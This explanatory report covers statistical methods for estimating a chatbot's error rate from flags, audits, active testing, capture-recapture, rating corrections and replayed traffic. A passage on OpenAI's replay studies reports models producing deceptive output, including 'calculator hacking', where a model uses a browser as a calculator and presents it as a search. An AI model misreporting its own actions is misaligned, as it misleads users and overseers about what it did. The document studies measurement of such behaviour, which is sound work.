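Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers, of which 900 look low-risk and 100 look high-risk. It checks a random 10 of the low-risk answers and finds 1 error, and a random 50 of the high-risk answers and finds 20. The raw error rate is 21 ÷ 60 = 35%. But each low-risk answer had a 10 in 900 chance of selection and so counts 90 times, while each high-risk answer had a 50 in 100 chance and counts twice:

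(1 × 90 + 20 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 13%.

The weighted rate is right on average, but this 13% estimate is very imprecise because the single low-risk error contributes 9 of the 13 percentage points. If the developer had found no low-risk errors, the estimate would have been 4%, and with two it would have been 22%. With one error in ten checks, the 95% confidence interval for the true low-risk rate is about 0.3% to 45%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 4% and 44%.

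If the true rates are 10% and 40%, the developer would have done better to check 60 answers at random. The table shows the standard error of the estimate, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true value.

| How the developer uses 60 checks | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 low-risk, 50 high-risk | 21 | 8.5 points |
| 60 at random from all 1,000 | 8 | 4.2 points |
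| 51 low-risk, 9 high-risk | 9 | 4.0 points |

The first split finds by far the most errors but gives by far the worst estimate. The last split follows *Neyman allocation*, which makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the results within it. Here it is only slightly better than random sampling. A developer that wants both errors to fix and a good estimate of how common they are may need two separate samples.

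### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea one answer at a time. The model under test stays fixed, and a second model, called a *surrogate*, predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. The tester draws answers at random, giving a higher chance to those with larger predicted errors, and can update the surrogate after each check.

Simple weights don't quite work here, because the tester doesn't put answers back after checking them and the chances change as it goes along. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, had already worked out weights for this situation. Suppose the tester checks M answers out of N. The estimate is

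(v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v_M L_M) ÷ M,

where L_m is the loss on the m-th answer checked (1 if it contains an error and 0 if not, in the simplest case). Its weight is

v_m = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the chance that the tester would pick that answer out of those still unchecked. If all the remaining answers are equally likely, q_m is 1 ÷ (N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. With 60 checks out of 1,000, a first pick that was twice as likely as average gets a weight of 0.53, and one that was a tenth as likely gets 9.5.

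The estimate varies least when the tester picks answers with probability proportional to their loss. If 130 of the 1,000 answers contain an error, the tester would pick only from those 130, each with a chance of 1 in 130. A single check would then get a weight of 0.13 and give exactly the right error rate, 13%. This would require already knowing which answers are wrong, so the tester relies on the surrogate's predictions instead. The closer these are to the real errors, the less the estimate varies.

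Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on a simple linear model and on neural networks that classify small images. Without weights, the estimates overstated the error because active learning had picked hard examples. The weights removed this bias, although the estimates for the linear model varied a lot because the selection rule was poor.

Correcting the bias when training on the selected examples helped the linear model but slightly hurt some of the neural networks. Neural networks tend to fit their training data too closely, which makes their errors look rarer than they are. Hard examples make errors look more common, so the two biases partly cancel. A lopsided set of examples can therefore be good for training and still give a misleading error rate.

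In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. For a network trained on only 250 images of clothing, using the network's own uncertainty gave worse results than random sampling. A random forest, a simpler model, worked best there, even though it needed less compute. It made different mistakes from the network, so it could identify errors that the network was confident about.

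Kossen and colleagues also gave every example a minimum chance of selection, so that no weight could become enormous. In the 60-check example, the estimate is so unreliable because each low-risk answer has a weight of 90.

### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every check would take a lot of computation for a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoid this by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and not updating it afterwards. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model it helps to test. In their main experiments, which tested Llama 2 models on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, the error in the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

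The method failed when Berrada and colleagues tested the largest version of Llama 2 on film reviews with that same version as the surrogate. They traced the failure to wrong labels, which they found on 75% of the 45 reviews where the model seemed to do worst. A strong surrogate would be confident about such reviews and rarely pick them, so each one it did pick would probably get a large weight. The same could happen with the 1,000 answers above. If the checker was wrong about the one low-risk error, the estimate should have been 4% instead of 13%. It would be worth having a second expert confirm any error with a weight of 90.

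(Berrada and colleagues also provide a way to estimate the likely error from a single run, which is all a developer normally has. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time.)

Two 2026 studies extend active testing beyond simple classification. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned each medical or scientific multiple-choice question into a statement for the model to judge true or false, so that its confidence would be comparable across questions. Picking the statements Llama 3.1 8B was least certain about gave nearly twice the estimation error of random sampling on average, and more than four times on one medical dataset. They attribute this to "silent failures", where the model is confident but wrong.

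Their best rule cut the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling. They describe it as giving less weight to answers where the model is deceptively confident, but the printed formula does the opposite, giving a score of about 2.3 to a statement the model judges with 99% confidence and 0.7 to one it judges with 50%. If they used the formula as printed, the rule may have worked because it led them to check more of the confident answers.

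*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the weights from Farquhar and colleagues did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The surrogate often gave a low chance of selection to questions that were hard for the tested model, and the large weights those questions then received dominated the estimate.

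The researchers went back to sampling from groups. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, then sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers differed in meaning. They checked somewhat more questions in the groups with more disagreement and weighted each group by its size. For the same precision, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. With GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it needed 22 labels instead of 30.

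Under their rule, the chance of a check varies much less between groups than under the split of 10 and 50 checks. A constant in the rule limits this difference, so a question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to get a check as one in the most certain group. In the first row of the table above, a high-risk answer was 45 times as likely to get a check as a low-risk one.

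Saving about a fifth of an expert's time is useful, but these tests used questions with a definite answer that a program could extract. A chatbot's biography of a composer may instead contain fifteen claims. A small model could also repeat the same wrong birthplace all ten times it is asked.

### Why weighting can't repair user flags

A user's flag also selects an answer for checking, but the developer didn't set the probability of that selection. The developer can't calculate it without knowing how often users notice failures and how often they report the ones they notice, and it usually knows neither rate.

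In the earlier example of a million answers, users flagged 300 of the 10,000 noticeable errors (3%) and 100 of the 40,000 hidden ones (0.25%). A developer who knew these rates could count each flag on a noticeable error as about 33 errors and each flag on a hidden error as 400, and would arrive at the correct total of 50,000. If the developer wrongly believed that users notice 10% of hidden errors instead of 5%, it would count each of those flags as 200 errors and arrive at 30,000, and it could not detect the mistake from the flags alone.

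Even the right weights work only if the flagged errors resemble the unflagged ones of the same kind. A wrong dose that a pharmacist flags may come from a technical question about a hospital drug, and weighting it by 400 won't make it represent the mistakes the model makes when parents ask about cough syrup.

The example also included 20,000 errors of a third type, such as invented contract clauses, that users never recognise. Their chance of selection is zero, so they can't be weighted by the inverse of that chance. Farquhar and colleagues show that when some examples have no chance of selection, an otherwise correct estimate falls short on average by exactly the total loss on those examples divided by the size of the whole pool. The true error rate here is 70,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 7%, and the missing errors account for 2 percentage points of it, so a developer with perfect weights for the other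 two types would get 5%.

To estimate an error rate, a developer needs every error to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Correct answers can have zero chance of selection without harming the estimate, because they add nothing to the error count.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest an easy way to meet this requirement by picking answers at random some of the time and following any other rule the rest of the time. A developer who can check 1,000 answers could pick 900 that are flagged or suspicious and 100 at random from the whole million. Every answer would then have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. The checker would find an error of the third type in about two of the 100 random answers, if able to recognise it.

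*Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) proposes a similar compromise for data already collected under a known selection rule. It keeps the old data and adds a small number of labels chosen to correct the bias. Reweighting the old data alone is inefficient if the rule rarely selected from important parts of the population, and starting again with a random sample discards the existing data. A developer with user flags can also add labels, but has to work out where flags are sparse without knowing the rule that produced them.

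### Searching for confident errors

Random checks can take a long time to find a rare error. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the system misses 5% of those, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. They point out that a customer will eventually report a fraudulent card payment, but usually nobody reports a hateful page that the system passed as harmless.

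Checking the pages where the system is least certain finds more errors, but mostly near misses. Attenberg and colleagues wanted *unknown unknowns*, cases where the system is confident and wrong. In 2011 they described a game that paid people online to find such pages. Players earned up to 50 cents for each page the system got wrong, and the amount rose with the system's confidence. Other people then checked the submissions.

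In the first version of the game, players had to wait for a verdict and couldn't tell how they were doing. When the researchers showed them the system's classification immediately, many submitted harmless pages that the system had classed as hateful, which were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the system was wrong. Splitting the game into two tasks, one for each direction of error, solved much of this.

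In the final version, 27% of the pages players submitted for hate speech were errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly across the system's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors players found were pages the system had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. A model trained on some of the players' finds could classify others fairly well, which suggests that the errors had something in common.

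These percentages measure how good the players were at finding errors, so they can't be turned into an error rate for the system. Players also have to recognise an error to submit it, although they have an advantage over ordinary users because they are paid to look.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, let a program direct the search, so that people only have to check the cases it picks. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. It learned to rely on colour and so confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search works in two steps:

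1. The program takes the images that the classifier confidently labelled as cats, and groups them by visual features and by how confident the classifier was.
2. A person checks one image from each group. After that, the program chooses each new check by weighing how many errors a group has produced against how little it has explored that group.

The program soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and checked few of the white cats. On this dataset it did better than checking images at random or checking those the classifier was least certain about.

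The method assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the program has features that distinguish those clusters. If either assumption fails, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, the method can do no better than blind search. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that has learned a whole subject badly. The second is harder to satisfy, because an invented contract clause may look just like a real one unless the program also has the contract.

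Both kinds of search are better at discovering a type of error than at measuring how often it occurs. But once a developer knows that its model invents contract clauses, it can separate out all answers about contracts and have a lawyer check fifty of them at random.

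## Estimating the errors nobody flagged

When a lawyer checks fifty random answers about contracts, the developer can estimate the error rate for contracts. Having experts check a random sample of all traffic gives an estimate for the whole product, including the errors that no user flagged. This is the most reliable method, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the methods that need less of it all rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

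### The random audit

Suppose experts check 1,000 random answers and find errors in 50. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The margin is almost the same whether the product gave a million answers that month or a hundred million.

If the experts find no errors in 1,000 random answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small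 trial gives a high upper limit even if the true rate is tiny.

Audits must cover many answers to find rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous advice about a dose, an audit of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the problem entirely. Experts would have to check 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At 15 minutes each, this would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of work for one person. They would have to check about 500,000 answers to find 50 such errors, which would give the same relative precision as the 5% estimate.

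Even when checking takes little effort, rare failures are hard to count precisely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 outputs, for which the 95% interval is about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs less sampling because it repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the failure. This saves computing time, but a person or an automated check still has to recognise the failure.

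Experts miss errors too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before trusting a finding of none. If the experts in the audit catch 80% of errors, the 50 they found imply a total of about 62, and the upper limit after an audit that finds no errors rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%. If they never catch invented contract clauses because they don't have the contract, the audit tells the developer nothing about those errors.

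### Adding the flags to the audit

A developer who has both flags and an audit can combine them. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community that offers voluntary disease tests. People who feel ill are more likely to come, so these results alone give a poor estimate of how many residents are infected. The community can fix this by also testing a small random sample of all residents, which Lyles and colleagues call the anchor stream.

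Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, work out the version in which the voluntary stream records only positive results. User flags are like this, because an answer without a flag may be right or wrong. The estimate is

total errors = confirmed flagged errors + unflagged errors in the audit × (all other answers ÷ other answers audited),

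where "other answers" means everything except the confirmed flagged errors.

Suppose a company's internal assistant gives 10,000 answers, and staff flag 300 that turn out to be wrong. Experts then audit a random sample of 1,000 answers and find 50 errors, 30 of which staff had already flagged. The other 20 were among the 970 unflagged answers in the sample, which implies about 200 errors among all 9,700 unflagged answers. Adding the 300 flagged errors gives an estimated total of 500. The audit alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 65 instead of 42.

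This method works no matter how unevenly people flag errors, because the developer doesn't need to know why they flagged some and not others. It does require a sample chosen without regard to the flags, and the experts must judge that sample correctly. Doerfler and colleagues used the method to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, combining reports to a cancer registry with a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

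For a public chatbot, the flags add almost no precision to the estimate. When errors are fairly rare, using the flags multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − share of errors flagged). Staff in this example flagged 60% of the errors, but in the earlier example of a million answers, users flagged only 400 of 50,000 errors, or 0.8%. Using those flags would cut the standard error by about 0.4%.

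### Two imperfect checkers

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it for counting animals. They catch some, mark them, let them go and later catch another batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s, with two inspectors in place of the two trapping days and defects in place of the animals:

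total = (errors one checker found × errors the other found) ÷ errors both found.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 noticeable errors and 400 hidden ones. Users catch 60% of the noticeable errors and 5% of the hidden ones, and we assume for now that they flag every error they catch. Reviewers read the same answers and catch 90% of the noticeable errors and 40% of the hidden ones.

| | True number | Users found | Reviewers found | Both found | Estimate |
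|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable errors | 100 | 60 | 90 | 54 | 100 |
| Hidden errors | 400 | 20 | 160 | 8 | 400 |
| All errors together | 500 | 80 | 250 | 62 | 323 |

The pooled estimate is about a third too low. The formula uses the reviewers' list to estimate what share of all errors users caught. Users caught 62 of the reviewers' 250 errors, or 25%, so the developer concludes that the 80 errors users found are 25% of the total. But users caught only 16% of all 500. The reviewers' list, like the users', has too many easy errors, so it overstates the share that users caught. Users and reviewers together missed 232 errors, but the pooled estimate implies that they missed about 55.

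Estimating each type separately removes the problem here, because users and reviewers are independent within each type. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) relies on a similar assumption, that two lists are independent once the analyst accounts for other recorded characteristics. The developer can sort errors by subject or by kind, such as wrong dates and broken code, but can't define "hidden" as "users missed it", because that would be circular.

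The separate estimates are also less precise than they look. Users and reviewers have only 8 hidden errors in common, so the estimate of 400 has a standard error of about 107. If they had happened to share 10 errors, the estimate would have been 320, and with 6 it would have been 533.

Real users make this much worse because they rarely report the errors they notice. If they flagged 5% of the errors they caught, the developer would have 4 flags, and about 3 would match the reviewers' list. The pooled estimate would be 500 with two matches, 333 with three and 250 with four. Low reporting doesn't bias the estimate when it affects both types equally, but it leaves very few matches to estimate from.

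### Shared blind spots

Two checkers share a blind spot when each is more likely to miss the errors that the other misses. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this kind of dependence is common in public health and demography and makes the estimated total too low.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections to measure how far capture-recapture estimates fall below the true number of defects. Each document had 30 defects, and two inspectors of equal ability looked for them. Each inspector had a 72% chance of catching an easy defect and an 8% chance of catching a hard one. They ran each set of conditions 1,000 times. The median estimate from the standard formula was 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard,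 and 57% too low when two thirds were hard.

A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who find 20 of 30 defects when their organisation wants them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the document passes either way. Of the six methods they compared, they preferred Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count so it still gives an answer when the inspectors find no defects in common.

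*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the methods on real inspections, in which NASA software professionals read requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates were generally below the true number, and no method met the study's standard of accuracy with fewer than four inspectors. A developer might try to reach four by adding automatic judges, but judges built on similar models probably miss many of the same errors.

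The estimate can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested such estimates on defects that student teams had made by accident in real requirements documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Overestimates can happen when the checkers look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers and AI systems mostly commented on different paragraphs of the same papers. If users flag mainly broken code and reviewers check mainly facts, their lists will overlap little, and the formula will give too large a total.

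Mistaken flags have the same effect. If the users in the example had also flagged 20 correct answers and nobody had removed them, their list would have 100 entries, 62 of them still shared with the other list, and the pooled estimate would be 403. This is closer to 500 only because one mistake partly cancels another.

A developer who knows roughly how strong the dependence is can report a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to do this. In the example, the odds that users caught an error were about four times as high if reviewers had caught it too. The developer wouldn't know that number, but might assume that it lies between one and five. The estimated total would then be between 323 and 541, which is a wide range but includes the true total.

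Capture-recapture estimates how many errors both checkers happened to miss, but it leaves out errors that neither could have caught, even when each type is estimated separately. Suppose the answers also contain 200 invented contract clauses, which users don't read and reviewers can't verify. Both lists stay the same, so the estimates by type still add up to 500 when the true total is 700.

### Correcting the feedback itself

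Morandi and Viswanathan try to estimate quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without checking any answers. They sort conversations by topic and estimate three numbers for each topic: the share of answers that are good, the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, and the share of dissatisfied users who do. They then average the quality estimates, weighting each topic by its share of traffic rather than its share of ratings.

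For each topic, the developer has only the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down from which to estimate three numbers (the share of answers that are good, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings). Suppose 10,000 conversations about cooking receive 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Perhaps half the answers are good, and 2% of all users leave ratings. Or perhaps 80% are good, and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to leave ratings (5% against 1.25%). Both explanations fit the counts exactly, and more ratings wouldn't help the developer choose between them.

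Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by adding prior knowledge about how people use the buttons. They start by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Both figures are loose, and the data can shift them. They make no strong assumption about how good the answers are.

They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers, counted a score of 7 or more as good, and dropped about half the answers because they didn't fit into any topic. They then simulated users who rated only some answers, hid the remaining scores, and tried to recover the overall share of good answers, which was 62.5%.

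| Dissatisfied users' chance of leaving a rating, relative to satisfied users' | Error of the raw average | Error with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Up to 3 times | 18 points | 4.4 points |
| Up to 10 times | 36 points | 7.7 points |
| Up to 30 times | 43 points | 12.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives errors of 4 to 13 points with prior knowledge and 25 to 43 for the raw average, but the 25 looks like a mistake for 2.5. The difference matters because the correction makes the estimate worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave ratings.

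Without the prior knowledge, the same kind of model was 22 to 33 points off at the "up to 10 times" setting, not much better than the raw average. With that knowledge, the 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it was typically about 40 points wide. With an interval that wide, a developer could tell a very good product from a very bad one, but couldn't detect the improvement from one model to the next.

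The test was also favourable, because the simulated satisfied users left ratings 7% of the time on average, as the model assumed, though the rate varied from 2% to 12% by topic. A real developer would have to estimate that rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating it from the product's feedback counts by assuming that about half the answers are good. In their example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, which makes dissatisfied users twice as likely to leave ratings. If 80% of the answers were actually good, the same counts would make them eight times as likely. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the loose priors can compensate for this sort of mistake, which may be true for moderate ones. They also suggest comparing the result with a small set of conversations that people have judged. That seems a better idea, and it is more or less a random audit if the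 developer picks the conversations at random.

A more basic problem with a flagged set of factual errors is that the model estimates how often a person would rate an answer as satisfactory, so an answer with an unnoticed error counts as good. The method therefore corrects for the report rate but not the notice rate. In the earlier example of a million answers, 50,000 contained errors and users noticed 8,000. If those were the only dissatisfied users, a perfect correction would give a failure rate of 0.8%, when the true error rate was 5%.

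### Replaying representative traffic

OpenAI's check on representative traffic doesn't depend on users reacting. A new model rewrites the last answer in ordinary conversations, and an automatic grader labels the results. Before using the check for GPT-5.5, OpenAI tried it on GPT-5.4 Thinking with conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that traffic and OpenAI's processing change over time, and that the settings of real conversations are hard to recreate. The estimates also cover only the model, so other safeguards should make the real rates lower. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour. The pilot covered disallowed content and deception, but not factual errors in general.

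In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such estimates match what happens after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, the prediction would typically be about 15 or 7.

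They also compared the method with prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. A flagged set is similar, except that users select the examples. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replaying ordinary traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The selected prompts predicted it 54% of the time, about what chance would give.

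The assumption that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, predictions from replayed traffic were more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate overall. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most. The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behave differently, rather than to changes in what users ask.

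The study also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A lawyer's conversation about an uploaded contract, for example, would be missing. Like any sample, this one also misses very rare behaviours. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

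OpenAI says the technique could estimate any property of a model's answers, so a developer with a suitable grader could use it to estimate factual errors. But the tests of its accuracy would be less reassuring for this use, because Williams and colleagues used the same automatic graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all false claims both times, the prediction can match the later measurement perfectly and still be half the true rate.

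Experts can correct for this by checking some of the grader's verdicts, including its passes. Suppose the grader reads 100,000 replayed answers and marks 4,000 as wrong. Experts check 200 of these and confirm 180, or 90%. They also check 800 of the 96,000 that passed and find 16 errors, or 2%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 4,000 × 0.90 + 96,000 × 0.02 = 5,520 errors, or about 5.5%. The 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the experts had checked 1,000 answers at random. More than a third of the estimated errors are in answers that the grader passed.

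### Planting errors to measure what people miss

The audit and the replay estimate how many errors there are, but not what share of them users notice. Counting how many of an audit's errors users had flagged would reveal little about that share. At the 0.8% rate in the example, an audit that finds 50 errors would probably include no flagged ones, and a missing flag doesn't show whether the user noticed the error.

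Researchers can directly measure whether people notice errors by planting them in answers, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. A developer can't ethically insert false claims into real users' answers, so this method needs paid participants.

Tests of AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers offer some useful designs. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes errors that contradict something else in the same paper. One changes a 2.25-times speed-up to 2.5 in one place while the results still give 2.25. Others turn "performs comparably" into a claim of consistent superiority, or reverse the direction of a trend. Because the rest of the paper contradicts each change, there is little room to dispute that it is an error. Sorting the errors into categories also lets researchers measure a separate detection rate for each.

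Those rates vary widely between reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best two systems found 61% and 71% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% of 180 in machine-learning papers. Two openly available models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. A developer who used one of those models as an auditor would get a very low error rate and could mistake missed errors for good performance.

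A developer can test its human experts in the same way. Suppose it mixes 50 answers with planted errors into the audit and the experts find 40. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Correcting the audit's 5% error rate for missed errors raises it to about 6.2%, with a range of roughly 5.6% to 7.5% from uncertainty in the detection rate alone.

This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An altered number may be easier to find than a mistake that is consistent with the surrounding text. The planted errors in Briand and colleagues' documents were a better choice, because people had actually made those mistakes while developing the software. A chatbot developer could similarly plant errors that specialists have confirmed in an earlier model's answers, though these would still be limited to errors that somebody managed to find.

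A low score can also mean that a reviewer saw an error and didn't mention it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* points out that two of the systems it tested give only their five to ten most important comments on each paper. Asking participants afterwards whether they saw a particular problem would separate how often they notice problems from how often they report them.

### Matching the method to the budget

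The table assumes that an expert needs 15 minutes for each answer and that the true error rate is around 5%.

| What the developer has | What to do | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 expert hours | Check 200 random answers | A margin of about 3 points, or an upper limit of 1.5% if there are no errors |
| 260 expert hours | Check 1,000 random answers, plus 50 with planted errors | A margin of about 1.4 points, and an estimate of what the experts miss |
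| 250 expert hours and a lot of computing | Grade 100,000 replayed answers automatically and have experts check 1,000 of the verdicts | A margin of about 0.9 points if the grader is as good as in the example |
| Two teams that have already reviewed the same answers | Capture-recapture, separately for each kind of error | A rough total, probably too low |
| Thumbs ratings and no expert time | Morandi and Viswanathan's correction | An estimate of satisfaction, within about 20 points either way |

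Outsiders who have no access to production traffic can replay public conversations. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

For rare and severe errors, the developer can save the most time by narrowing the search. If the dangerous advice about doses occurs in one answer in 10,000 overall, but only in answers to questions about medicines, and those are 1% of traffic, then one in 100 of those answers contains it. A pharmacist who checks 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. This takes 75 hours, compared with 7,500 hours for the same chance when sampling from all traffic. However, the narrower search will miss the same advice in answers to other questions, such as one about feeding a sick dog.

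## Comparing two models on flagged cases

Once a pharmacist has counted one model's errors about doses, the developer will want to know whether the next model makes fewer. Even if both models answer the same flagged prompts, the newer one can score better without being any better overall, because the prompts are difficult mainly for the model whose answers users flagged.

### Why the source model starts behind

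Suppose the source model's chance of error varies from prompt to prompt, following a Beta(1, 9) distribution across all traffic. This distribution covers values from 0 to 1 and has a mean of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. The chance of error is below 7.4% for half of all prompts and above 30% for 4% of them.

Each user asks once, and some of those who get a wrong answer flag it. Prompts where the model often errs produce more flags, so they are overrepresented in the flagged set. Prompts with a chance of error above 30% make up 15% of that set, compared with 4% of all prompts. If the chance of error across all prompts follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, one observed failure adds 1 to the first parameter. The flagged set then follows Beta(2, 9), which has a mean of 2 ÷ 11, or 18%.

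If the developer reruns the same model on the flagged prompts, the model gets 18% of them wrong, so it appears to fix 82% of the cases even though it hasn't changed. Each prompt entered the set partly because it was hard and partly because the model was unlucky that time, and the bad luck mostly doesn't recur. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The developer then tries a second model that is equally good overall but has unrelated weaknesses. The flagged prompts are no harder than average for this model, so it errs on 10% of them. The source model errs on 18%, so the second model appears to make 45% fewer errors, although it is no better overall. Even a model that errs on 15% of all traffic, 1.5 times the source model's rate, would appear to make 17.5% fewer errors than the source model.

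The example assumes that reruns are independent, that users flag the same share of errors on easy and hard prompts, and that the flags and the grader are always right. It also assumes a particular spread of prompt difficulty, which greatly affects the answer. In every row below, the source model errs on 10% of all traffic.

| Source model's chance of error | Its error rate when rerun on flagged prompts | Apparent reduction for an equally good, unrelated model |
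|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 10% | 0% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 18% | 45% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9), so mostly near 0% or near 100% | 55% | 82% |
| 100% on a tenth of prompts and 0% on the rest | 100% | 90% |

The more persistent a model's errors are, the larger its handicap. If the chance of error across prompts has mean m and variance v, the source model's error rate on its own flagged prompts is m + v ÷ m. An equally good model whose chances of error have the same variance and a correlation of r with the source model's has an error rate of m + r × v ÷ m on those prompts. With Beta(1, 9) and a correlation of 0.5, the second model errs on 14% of the flagged prompts, and the apparent reduction in errors is 22.5%, compared with 45% with no correlation.

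### How persistent and how widely shared errors are

Models make both persistent and random errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran models 15 times on questions they had answered wrongly and called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern still holds for today's models, a larger share of a better source model's errors will be persistent, which moves it down the table.

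The balance also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) changed the structure of multiple-choice prompts, for example by shuffling the options. On a set of medical questions, overall accuracy barely moved, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was similar but the errors mostly stayed the same. Regression to the mean would therefore remove more failures from a flagged set full of medical guesses than from one full of popular myths.

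*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, shows regression to the mean. It was meant to include only questions that existing models got wrong, but those models scored above zero on the final set. The paper attributes this to "inherent noise in model inference" and warns against reading small gains near zero as progress.

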